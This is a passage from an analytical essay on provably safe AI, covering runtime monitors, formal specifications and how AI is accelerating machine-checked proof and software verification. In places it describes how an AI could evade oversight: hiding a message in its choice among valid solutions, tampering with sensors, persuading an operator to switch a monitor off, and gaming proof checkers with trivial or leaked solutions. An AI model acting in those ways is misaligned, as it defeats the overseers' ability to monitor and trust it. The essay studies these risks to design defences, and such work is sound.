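A dishonest system can't get a false proof accepted, but it could meet the specification and exploit the choices left open. If 1,000 different programs would all pass, the choice among them can carry a hidden message of about ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one. The system can then only give the right answer or decline to answer, so it conveys at most one bit. This suits problems such as finding the cheapest plan, which may well have a single answer. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and where uniqueness is too demanding, she suggests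 limiting how much information the choice can contain.

The physicist Max Tegmark takes this approach further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. The network can instead write a conventional program, which people can deploy once a checker has accepted the program's proof. The finished product then contains no neural network.

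With this design, a more capable frontier model narrows the gap between verified and frontier AI. The developer of verified AI can use the same model to write better programs, and it will probably find more of the proofs. The developer has to replace the old model but can keep the checker and any existing specifications. Verified AI still requires extra work to produce the proofs, can't use any output that the model can't prove, and covers only tasks for which somebody has written a specification.

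### The surroundings

A car's controller may issue ten commands a second, and whether a command is safe depends on where the car will be afterwards. Engineers can handle this with a design called simplex, which is much older than today's AI. An advanced controller runs the machine, a simple backup can always bring it to safety, and a monitor switches between them. In the classic version, engineers certify only the backup and the switching mechanism. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that the machine then stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a single predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls, then pulls up.

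Even a backup controller can be hard to certify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance certification with checks while the machine is running. Their method doesn't need to know how either controller works internally, so both can be neural networks. They prove that the design is safe, and in one case study it prevents collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

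The central idea is the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the backup can still reach safety. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 82 metres ahead. The backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/12 metres to stop the car from a speed of v. The car is in the recoverable region as long as the lorry is further away than that. The advanced controller issues a command every tenth of a second, and each command is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared.

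| State | Speed (m/s) | Distance to lorry (m) | Braking distance (m) | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | Yes |
| After one command | 30.3 | 79.0 | 76.5 | Yes |
| After two commands | 30.6 | 75.9 | 78.0 | No |

Before each command takes effect, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still stop the car in time afterwards. It allows the first command, which passes this test, but rejects the second and hands control to the backup, which stops the car about 2.5 metres from the lorry. Because the monitor checks individual commands rather than the advanced controller's general behaviour, it needs only a few lines of arithmetic, which would be the same for a controller with 300 neurons or a trillion parameters.

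The arithmetic is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the lorry at about 61 km/h even though every calculation is correct. A careful engineer would assume the worst plausible road, or have the car measure the grip while driving and allow a longer braking distance to match.

A more capable frontier model leaves the gap roughly where it was. It doesn't make the safety proof harder, and the verified product can use the new model as its advanced controller, so it gets most of the improvement that an unverified rival gets. But the monitor blocks some good decisions. An excellent driver might see that the lorry is about to pull away and correctly decide not to brake, which this monitor would never allow. The better the advanced controller becomes, the more often the monitor will be wrong to overrule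 it, so the gap could slowly widen for tasks where the best decisions lie outside the recoverable region.

This also assumes that the advanced controller can act only through the commands that the monitor checks. In the HACMS trials the barriers held against human hackers, but a much more capable AI system might tamper with the sensors or persuade an operator to switch the monitor off. Ammann therefore excludes from her claim systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

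### The dispute over specifications

Proofs about outputs and surroundings avoid the problem of model size, but they depend heavily on specifications and world models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, thinks the approach fails here. He calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties this way. He also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are important.

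Part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection concerns what supporters call a sound over-approximation, a world model that includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. It is imprecise, but engineers can rely on it if it is true. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such models can be both true and informative for anything complicated. In driving, for example, a model in which any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment is safe, but a car relying on it would have to crawl along every street. Assuming that pedestrians will stay on the pavement lets the car go faster, but the resulting model will sometimes be wrong.

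He also says that monitoring a system at run time is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is less convincing, because the guarantee in the car example depends on the brakes working as the model assumes. A monitor can check whether they do, and so catch failures that the proof doesn't cover.

Omohundro would avoid the larger problem by choosing a different specification. He proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of safe DNA sequences and that a gatekeeper in each DNA synthesis machine block all others, so that nobody has to prove which sequences are harmless to people. This rule is easy to state and check, although it would also exclude useful sequences not yet approved. Ammann has suggested a more ambitious rule for viruses, based on modelling whether any of their proteins could help them enter a human cell. She accepts that it would block some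 helpful gene therapies and that it is too difficult for now.

Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the approach suits closed domains, and Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, but they disagree about the large area in between. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project instead of further argument. This seems fair, since the car and the DNA machine show only that some useful properties are easy to specify. The Safeguarded AI programme has dropped its planned call for physical applications, so the first substantial demonstration is more likely to be in software, where engineers already know how to write many of the specifications.

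## How far AI has sped up formal proof

The main reply to premise 1 is that formal methods matured slowly because people had to write the proofs, and AI systems now write many of them. If frontier AI can do most of that work, the time earlier methods took to mature is a poor guide to how long the next ones will take. The reply holds up well for the proofs themselves, but less well for the work that must be done before proving starts.

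### Propose, check and repair

In most AI proof systems, a language model proposes a program or a proof, and a checker tests it. If the attempt fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

Suppose a program loops through a list in order, looking for a value v. It returns the position of the first match, or −1 if it finds none. The specification requires that the entry at any position the program returns equal v, and that v not occur in the list if the program returns −1. A programmer could write both the program and the specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The list can have any length, so the verifier can't just run the loop to the end. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every round of the loop.

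The model might propose "v is not among the first i + 1 entries", where i is the number of entries the program has already passed. The verifier rejects this, because i is 0 before the first round and the first entry could be v. The model then tries "v is not among the first i entries". That is true at the start, when there are no such entries, and it stays true each time the program passes an entry that isn't v. When i reaches the length of the list, the statement means that v is nowhere in the list, which is the second requirement. The verifier accepts the program.

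*SkillForge* (2026) describes a typical set-up for Dafny. The main model, GPT-5.5, gets up to five rounds per program, and each check has a 30-second time limit. *SkillForge* records the pass rates of both the first and last attempts to measure how much the repairs add.

The model's share of the work depends on the language. Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust programs, leave most of the detailed reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model mainly has to write the program and enough hints, such as invariants, for the solver to succeed. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, the model usually has to find the proof itself and write it as a series of commands. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the main barrier as syntax in Dafny and Verus, and as proof search in Lean.

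Developers can also use the checker's results to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. For most tasks, someone has to judge which attempts succeeded, and human judges are slow and sometimes miss convincing mistakes. A proof checker can check millions of attempts, and its results don't depend on how convincing a proof sounds. Each proof it accepts can also serve as a new training example, which formal verification badly needs because people have written so few proofs about software.

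A model learns nothing from a theorem if all its attempts fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof deals with this by training on variations of hard theorems, which can include many easier ones. According to Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze*, DeepMind used its Gemini model to translate mathematical problems into Lean. Another part of the system then generated variations on each problem, some of them easier, and AlphaProof tried to prove or refute them.

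### From olympiad problems to open ones

AI sped up formal proof in mathematics first. The standard test was miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems that researchers have written in formal languages. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success rates had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. By May 2026 the leading systems were above 90 per cent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), so miniF2F no longer distinguishes them well.

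AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as Mundo Contact's *AlphaProof revoluciona el razonamiento matemático y apunta a colaborar con investigadores humanos* reports. Their score would have won a silver medal, one point short of gold. *Nature* published the details in November 2025, more than a year after the result.

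In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It says each advance solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its own list prices, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean.

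On 6 October OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average computing time per result at about three hours in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer product at the time.

Only about 42 per cent of the main results in this collection have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI originally released 722 manuscripts but withdrew three the day after publication, when someone found a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others. A proof checker easily catches sign errors, so the results without a Lean version deserve much less confidence. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have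 not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made a much bigger claim, that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, ran it through Lean's checker and expressed "full confidence" that it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written versions of that checker in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

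AI systems have also begun to do the tedious part of formal mathematics, which is closer to ordinary verification work. The start-up AxiomMath says its agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked Lean code. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, the definitions and results depend on one another, so the agents had to preserve those connections as well as prove individual theorems.

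Software is harder to verify than mathematics. A mathematician can state the Riemann Hypothesis in a few lines, so people can easily check that a 17-million-line proof ends with the right theorem. A statement of what a messaging app should do is much longer and may be wrong. Metz also writes in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems.

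### Programs with proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, 6,174 of them new, so no model could have memorised the solutions to those. The success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 in Verus and 27 in Lean. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the paper reports that the best score rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

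Those rates for writing programs are higher than any single model achieved. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) breaks down the same results and shows that a task counted as solved if any tested model solved it. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9 per cent of tasks in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean. It solved 12.9 per cent of the 62 BigNum tasks in Lean, and the other models solved none that it had missed. These scores are from 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then.

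The way a model is used can matter as much as the model's quality. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that verifies ordinary step-by-step programs in Lean. With small computing budgets, the system raised the solve rate on the Verina benchmark from 15 to 55 per cent. The rate kept rising, with no sign of levelling off, as the designers increased the budget by several orders of magnitude. One of the harder programs it verified was Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that students learn in their first or second year.

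### Proofs about a real kernel

A textbook algorithm is far easier to verify than an operating system. He, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the system they describe in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* on theorems from seL4, an operating system kernel. Its proofs are in Isabelle, an older proof assistant that works similarly to Lean.

Their system builds each proof one step at a time. A small language model trained on existing seL4 proofs generates 128 possible next steps. If Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries to repair it, for example by replacing a lemma that doesn't exist with one of similar name. Other tools then look for counterexamples and duplicates, so the search can skip hopeless or repeated positions. For one basic theorem about adding numbers, the model generated 8,445 steps, and this filtering left about 2,250 worth pursuing.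 If the search still fails, the system passes its most promising positions to Sledgehammer, a long-established tool that tries to finish proofs automatically.

| Measure | He and colleagues' system | Sledgehammer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved | 77.6% | 40.3% |
| Theorems proved in parts of seL4 left out of training | 69.8% | 40.9% |
| Share of the human-written proof lines replaced | 36.2% | 15.0% |

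An earlier AI system, FVEL, proved only 7.8 per cent of these theorems, so this is rapid progress. But conventional software could already prove 40 per cent, and the last line of the table shows that the new system mostly proved the easy ones. Human proofs average about three lines for the theorems it proved and about 18 for those it failed to prove. The system proved only about 20 per cent of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

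He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 71.1 per cent of the human effort, based on a simulation in which it was given the first part of each human proof and tried to finish it. That average counts a one-line proof as much as a hundred-line proof, so the 36.2 per cent is probably closer to the labour saved.

Frontier models without special training did badly. He et al. gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem with a three-step human proof. Both models invented lemmas that don't exist and misused a command specific to this kind of work, and several rounds of repair did not help. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so this single test may no longer reflect what frontier models can do.

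In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test of 660 theorems that seL4's developers consider important. Their model, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers, writes a whole proof in one go, and it proved 51.67 per cent of the theorems. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06 per cent, though on a different selection of theorems. The model also proved 53.88 per cent of 451 theorems from three projects on cryptography and related mathematics, so the method isn't limited to seL4.

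In all this work, people had already divided the problem into parts for the AI to prove. The seL4 developers had broken down the claim that the kernel is correct into about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, each small enough to prove. An AI that can prove most of these might not have been able to work out which ones were needed.

### Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger project, in which its researchers and a group of AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic code of libsignal, the library that the Signal messaging app uses to encrypt messages. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the researchers say the work took four weeks and that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol before, with or without AI.

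They verified the compiled machine instructions that run on a device, so the result doesn't depend on trusting a compiler. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first wrote Lean definitions of how an Arm processor's instructions, registers and memory behave and how Linux runs a program. People and agents then turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, such as keeping messages protected before and after an attacker temporarily gets into a device. Human experts reviewed every specification.

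The agents then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million lines connecting that reasoning to the machine code. They flagged one per cent of the material for people to recheck, and Lean checked the rest.

DeepMind also tested the specifications by putting two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into a copy of the code. AlphaProof Code proved that both altered versions were insecure. If the specifications had been too weak, the faulty versions could have passed. Two known bugs are a small sample, but few other projects in this area have tried anything similar.

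The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust, and it assumes the low-level cryptographic components work as intended, Libnanews' *Signal* reports. It doesn't cover the rest of the app, so it wouldn't reveal extra code that secretly copied a user's messages. The work went faster because the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of the code, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*. The next library to be verified may not have that advantage.

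Even with those limits, this is the best evidence against premise 1. Engineers used to spend years on comparable proofs, and such projects needed a customer as committed as RATP or Intel, whereas DeepMind did this one as a demonstration.

### The cost of a proof

The ideal comparison would be the cost per verified line of code before and after AI. The seL4 team verified about 900 lines of code per person-year. Signal has no equivalent figure because DeepMind has not disclosed the project's cost. The four weeks may also exclude the time spent building AlphaProof Code.

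Proof length gives a rough measure of the speedup. The seL4 team wrote roughly 44,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, the 6.5 million lines for Signal would have taken about 150 person-years. This almost certainly overstates the work saved, because AI-written proofs can be much longer than necessary, and reasoning about individual machine instructions takes more lines than reasoning about C.

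A second estimate can be made from the results of He and colleagues, whose system took an average of 139.1 minutes per successful proof on a server with six graphics processors. If each proof used all six, that is about 14 processor-hours, or around $40 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. A few very slow proofs raise the average, and the system found 58.4 per cent of its proofs within ten minutes. He and colleagues say that people often need hours or days to prove a theorem about a complex property, which would cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. But most of the theorems the system proved have short proofs, which an expert would also write quickly, and the $40 excludes failed attempts.

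These costs are low enough to change what is worth verifying, as inexpensive checking of track data did for metro manufacturers. An hour or two per proof is acceptable for a program that will run unchanged for years. That is far too slow to verify each command in a car that issues ten a second, but engineers can prove the car's monitor correct in advance.

AI proof tools will help the beachhead plan only if firms in the niche can get them. Google has not said whether it will sell AlphaProof Code, but other companies intend to sell something similar. Metz describes several, including &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett was one of the researchers behind *Reluplex*. These companies hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. That is still an ambition, but the small models that researchers trained for seL4 suggest that a supplier could do useful work without owning a frontier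 model.

### When a successful proof means little

Every success rate here counts proofs that a checker accepted, but some of those proofs are as worthless as a proof about the absolute-value program that always returns 0. Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse because it rewards any solution that passes the checker, and trivial solutions are often the easiest to find.

Researchers have several defences. *SkillForge* separately measures how often a verified program also behaves like a reference solution, which would expose a program that always returns 0. *WybeCoder* uses a language model to judge whether solutions are genuine step-by-step programs, to guard against what it calls specification leakage. For instance, if a specification defines the right answer as a formula that a computer can run, a model might copy the formula into its program and so prove only that the formula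 equals itself. Zhang and colleagues rejected any proof containing "sorry", an Isabelle command that makes the system accept a statement without proof.

These checks work on benchmarks because someone already knows what the right program looks like. A real project may have no reference solution, which leaves the specification as the only record of what the customer wanted. The benchmarks also supply the specification, whereas DeepMind's researchers say that most of their effort on Signal went into writing specifications, and that deciding what to prove becomes the hard question once proofs are easy to produce.

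Proofs can also stop working when programmers change the verified code, and changing one definition can affect hundreds of theorems that rely on it. *PROMISE* (2026) chose seL4 as a test partly because a useful proof has to remain valid as people update the code around it. Most benchmarks don't test whether a proof can be maintained after it is written.

Updating a verification tool can break a proof even when the code hasn't changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a program for moving data safely in memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The tool's newest version searches for proofs differently and could no longer confirm that the program was correct. Ochem, an executive at AdaCore, which sells such tools, knew how to repair the proof but never had the several days it would take. He eventually gave the job to an AI agent, along with the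 code and an article he had written about the original proof.

This kind of maintenance looks well suited to AI. The old proof contains most of the ideas, the checker shows what has broken, and nobody has to write a new specification. Repairing old proofs may be more valuable commercially than writing new ones, because a company that updates its software every week can't wait several days for an expert each time. So far there are few measurements of how well AI does it.

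### Whether the help came too late

In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, argued that AI would not help formal verification enough until it was too late. He accepted that AI was likely to get better at proving theorems, but he thought the greatest difficulties come before the proof, in modeling the world and specifying what is safe. He saw no sign that AI would soon transform that work. Even AI as capable as a human expert might not be enough, he argued, since human experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems without solving them. He concluded that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all.

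In an early 2025 reply, Ammann agreed that guaranteed-safe AI needed people to produce models and specifications much faster than ever before, but she expected AI to solve much of that problem without being superintelligent. An AI assistant could suggest parts of a model, propose changes and find surprising consequences that reveal a mistake, much as AI assistants already helped programmers. She wanted human experts to stay in charge of the models, because an AI system that wrote them alone could introduce its own errors or even deceive people.

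Ammann has been right about proof, and if anything too cautious. Omohundro had told Dickson that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026. AI's mathematical results in the past few months have gone well beyond that forecast, which sounded optimistic at the time. Dickson's point about expert labour also looks weak for software, because there were never many experts in formal methods and thousands of AI assistants were always likely to help.

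There is less evidence on modelling, but it slightly favours Ammann. In the Signal project, the agents helped to write the specifications and drafted a formal description of a processor and an operating system, which serves as a world model for a program. People reviewed the specifications much as Ammann had proposed. But engineers had designed the processor and documented how it should behave. Dickson's main examples were biological, such as predicting whether a new virus would harm people, and the human body has no design documents to work from. No result since 2024 comes close to modelling biology this way. A power grid is an intermediate case because its physics is well understood, but its equipment and customers don't always behave as expected.

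Dickson has a better case on timing. AI became good at proof before anyone built a superintelligence, but not before it became good at hacking. Metz reports that leading AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, and almost all of the world's software is still unverified.

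## The parts of maturation that faster proof does not shorten

Some verification specialists expect AI to speed up much more than proof writing. Galois' *High Voltage*, a project page from an American contractor, predicts that AI could cut software verification "from person-years to person-days", though it adds that this still has to be shown at scale. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* claims that formal verification could spread widely "in years not decades". But person-days measure effort, not the calendar years a method takes to mature. Before a method becomes routine, people also have to write specifications, test world models, satisfy regulators and persuade operators to install something new.

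### A bottleneck calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a method would take 15 years to mature and that proof accounts for half of that time. If AI makes proof 100 times faster, the 7.5 years spent on proof shrink to about four weeks, and the total falls to about 7.6 years. Making proof instant would save only another four weeks. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

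The result depends much more on proof's share of the 15 years than on how fast proof becomes.

| Proof's share of the 15 years | Total if proof is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.3 years | 12.0 years | 12.0 years |
| 50% | 8.3 years | 7.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 80% | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 90% | 2.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |

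The histories of earlier methods suggest that proof takes up less than half of maturation time. Engineers spent only about seven person-months on interactive proof for Paris Line 14, although the B method took roughly a decade from its introduction to carry passengers. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler had their main proofs in 2009 and still weren't in routine use eight years later. Missing proofs explain some of that delay. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified, and that CompCert's output can be slow because nobody has verified the more aggressive optimisations that other compilers use. AI could help with both, though according to the essay it probably won't quickly solve the conceptual problems of verifying programs that run several tasks at once.

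The calculation also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, a company can talk to regulators while its engineers are still working on proofs. This overlap shortens the total time, but faster proof may save nothing if the regulator finishes last.

Larger systems could also use up much of the gain. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from the few available measurements that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. If so, a system ten times larger needs a hundred times the effort, and AI that makes proof 100 times faster lets the same team verify only ten times as much code in the same time. Linux has about 4,000 times as many lines as seL4, so it would need about 16 million times the effort. The inference rests mainly on seL4, and proof effort might grow much more slowly for a program that divides more neatly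 into modules.

### Saying what people meant

A user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. She might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or drop every number that occurs more than once (1, 3, 4). An AI system could write either program and prove it correct against a matching specification. Lahiri (2026) uses this example in *Intent Formalization* to argue that validating specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only the user can say which specification is right.

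Experts also miss mistakes in specifications. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements.

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, describes a way to catch such errors automatically. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. A tool replaces this with a wrong answer, such as an empty list, and checks whether the specification rules it out. The more wrong answers a specification rules out, the more complete it is. A separate check confirms that it still allows the right ones. Across the whole evaluation, these checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were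 inconsistent. But the method needs some correct answers to start from, so somebody must already know what the program should do in those cases.

AI can also help users discover what they want. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. If she says that the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should not be 2, 2, the system discards every candidate that keeps repeats. Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, the proportion of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. That is a large improvement from a few yes-or-no questions, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

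This reply to the bottleneck argument works best where people have already agreed what a system should do. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to turn the published descriptions of 20 standard network formats into formal specifications, from which another tool generated verified code. The committees that wrote those standards had already spent years settling the details. For a grid controller, somebody still has to decide how much blackout risk is acceptable and whose supply to cut first. Ammann counts such choices among the programme's open problems, because the people a specification affects have to see it as legitimate. They may take years to agree, even if AI can show them the consequences of each option within minutes.

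General-purpose AI agents are even harder to specify. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes their programming model as "only partially specified". These agents also interpret ambiguous requests while taking actions with real side effects. Each new kind of request could need its own specification, so the work doesn't end when the first product ships.

It is reasonable to expect AI to cut the time it takes to draft and check specifications by more than half in software, and by much less where the delay comes from disagreement. Mistakes in specifications will also get through. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services.

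### Checking the model against the world

In August 1996 a power failure in western North America cut off about 7.5 million customers. When engineers later replayed the event on their computer planning model, the disturbance died away, but on the real grid the power swings had grown until the system broke apart. Engineers understood the basic physics, but the model misrepresented the behaviour of particular generators, loads and controls. A proof based on that model would have given no warning of the failure.

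To find such errors, engineers have to compare the model with measurements from real equipment, which can take a long time to collect. To be 95 per cent confident that a model is wrong in at most one step in a million, they need about three million steps in a row without an error, because a model with an error rate of one in a million would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many. At one step a second, three million steps take about 35 days.

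That is manageable, but 35 mild days in spring are poor evidence about a winter storm. If each step is the grid's response to a rare fault that strikes each site once a year, 1,000 sites would take 3,000 years to supply three million examples. Engineers therefore test components separately, cause faults deliberately in laboratories, and use physical theory to combine the results. These methods shorten the wait but add assumptions that may be wrong.

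A narrower question can make a model much easier to validate. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that proposals to screen DNA synthesis don't require simulating a whole human body. Similarly, a grid operator might validate a model of one substation long before anyone validates a model of the national grid. AI could help validate a model by searching old records for events that the model gets wrong, or by choosing the laboratory tests most likely to reveal a flaw.

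Run-time monitoring can also let operators start sooner, because a backup controller can take over if live measurements contradict the model. An operator can then install a system before fully validating its model and collect the missing data during normal operation. But the backup needs a sound model too. In the earlier example of a car approaching a lorry, a monitor that measured the road's grip would have to detect a wet surface while the car still had room to stop. Monitoring can considerably shorten the validation of the advanced controller's model, but it does little to shorten the validation of the backup's model, on which safety depends.

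### Getting a proof accepted

Aviation regulators allowed formal methods long before they explained in detail how to use them. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the industry's main software standard, let manufacturers propose formal methods as an alternative and justify them to the regulator. The next edition, DO-178C, came out in December 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The supplement describes how manufacturers can replace some tests with proof, but still requires tests on the actual hardware. The US regulator recognised the new documents in 2013, 21 years after DO-178B.

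A determined manufacturer did not have to wait that long. Airbus had already replaced some tests with proofs for software on the A380, which entered service in 2007. The wait mattered more to companies that lacked Airbus's expertise and couldn't afford to argue their own case from the beginning.

Machine learning is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, so European manufacturers began 2026 without settled rules. AI can draft an application or answer a regulator's questions in hours, but that does not shorten a three-month consultation.

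A regulator who understands proofs still has to know that the proof applies to the system she is assessing. Ammann argues that the guarantees of verified products need to transfer between organisations, so that a regulator or customer who did not produce the proof has good reason to rely on it. This is particularly difficult for AI that runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier could replace the approved model with a cheaper one without anyone noticing.

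FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, could solve that part of the problem. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. In tests with a 400-billion-parameter model, producing the proof had an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor, but a regulator could still check occasional replies.

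FlashProve also shows that a machine-checked proof can leave people with a lot to read. Its designers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound, but the protocol exists as a paper, a Lean version and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three agree. A person has to read the Lean statements to find out. Regulators would have to do the same with a supplier's specifications, probably with fewer specialists. Better tools might cut months from each application, but writing the first general rules will probably still take years.

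### Operators and their equipment

Approved software may still not find customers. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified version of the encryption software that protects web connections, but few people adopted it, and most stayed with the unverified OpenSSL. One obstacle, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, was that other programs would have had to be rewritten to call miTLS instead. Mozilla had a smaller problem with HACL*, a verified cryptography library, because the code its verification tools generated didn't match the style of the rest of Firefox. AI should be good at fixing both problems, and faster rewriting might have won miTLS many more users.

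Infrastructure operators have better reasons to be slow. They can't easily interrupt a power supply or a water plant to try new software, and according to the same essay, some are extremely cautious even about critical security patches. Their old software is also difficult to verify. COBOL, a language still common in finance and government, exists in many incompatible versions, and researchers who tried to describe it mathematically in the 1990s covered only 40 per cent of it. Replacing the old program avoids that problem, but then someone has to show that the new one does everything the operator relied on the old one to do.

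Operators also have to find people they trust to do the work. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) planned an August 2026 workshop on formal methods and AI in critical infrastructure. One of the questions in INL's *GRAINS Table of Questions August 13* (2026) is "Who do you Trust?" In the same month, *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposed a series of expert meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, to write guidance for operators who want to begin assessing their software with AI. Its advice was based partly on discussions with more than two dozen experts. If operators still need guidance on how to begin, few are likely to be ready to buy verified AI.

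Replacing equipment also adds delay. If an operator replaces its control units evenly over 20 years, only a quarter of its sites will have a new design five years after approval. This delay affects revenue and safety more than maturation as defined here, because a design can become the routine choice for new installations long before it has replaced every old one. A supplier can avoid much of the delay by selling software that runs on existing equipment.

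### Choosing a faster niche

Supporters of the beachhead plan can also start where these obstacles are smaller, as the Safeguarded AI programme did when it put cybersecurity first. For example, Firecracker, the program Amazon Web Services uses to separate its customers' programs, has about 50,000 lines of code. Amazon owns Firecracker and the machines it runs on, so it could approve a verified version without waiting for an aviation regulator or thousands of cautious operators. Testing is also quick, because engineers can run a program millions of times in an afternoon.

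AI data centres are another candidate. In June 2026, RAND published a study on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on (Society Speaks, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, 2026). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends designing special data centres for running AI models, with as few features as possible and formal methods for the critical components. RAND says developers can build them today with proven technology. Because they would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response and doesn't expect them to suit most customers.

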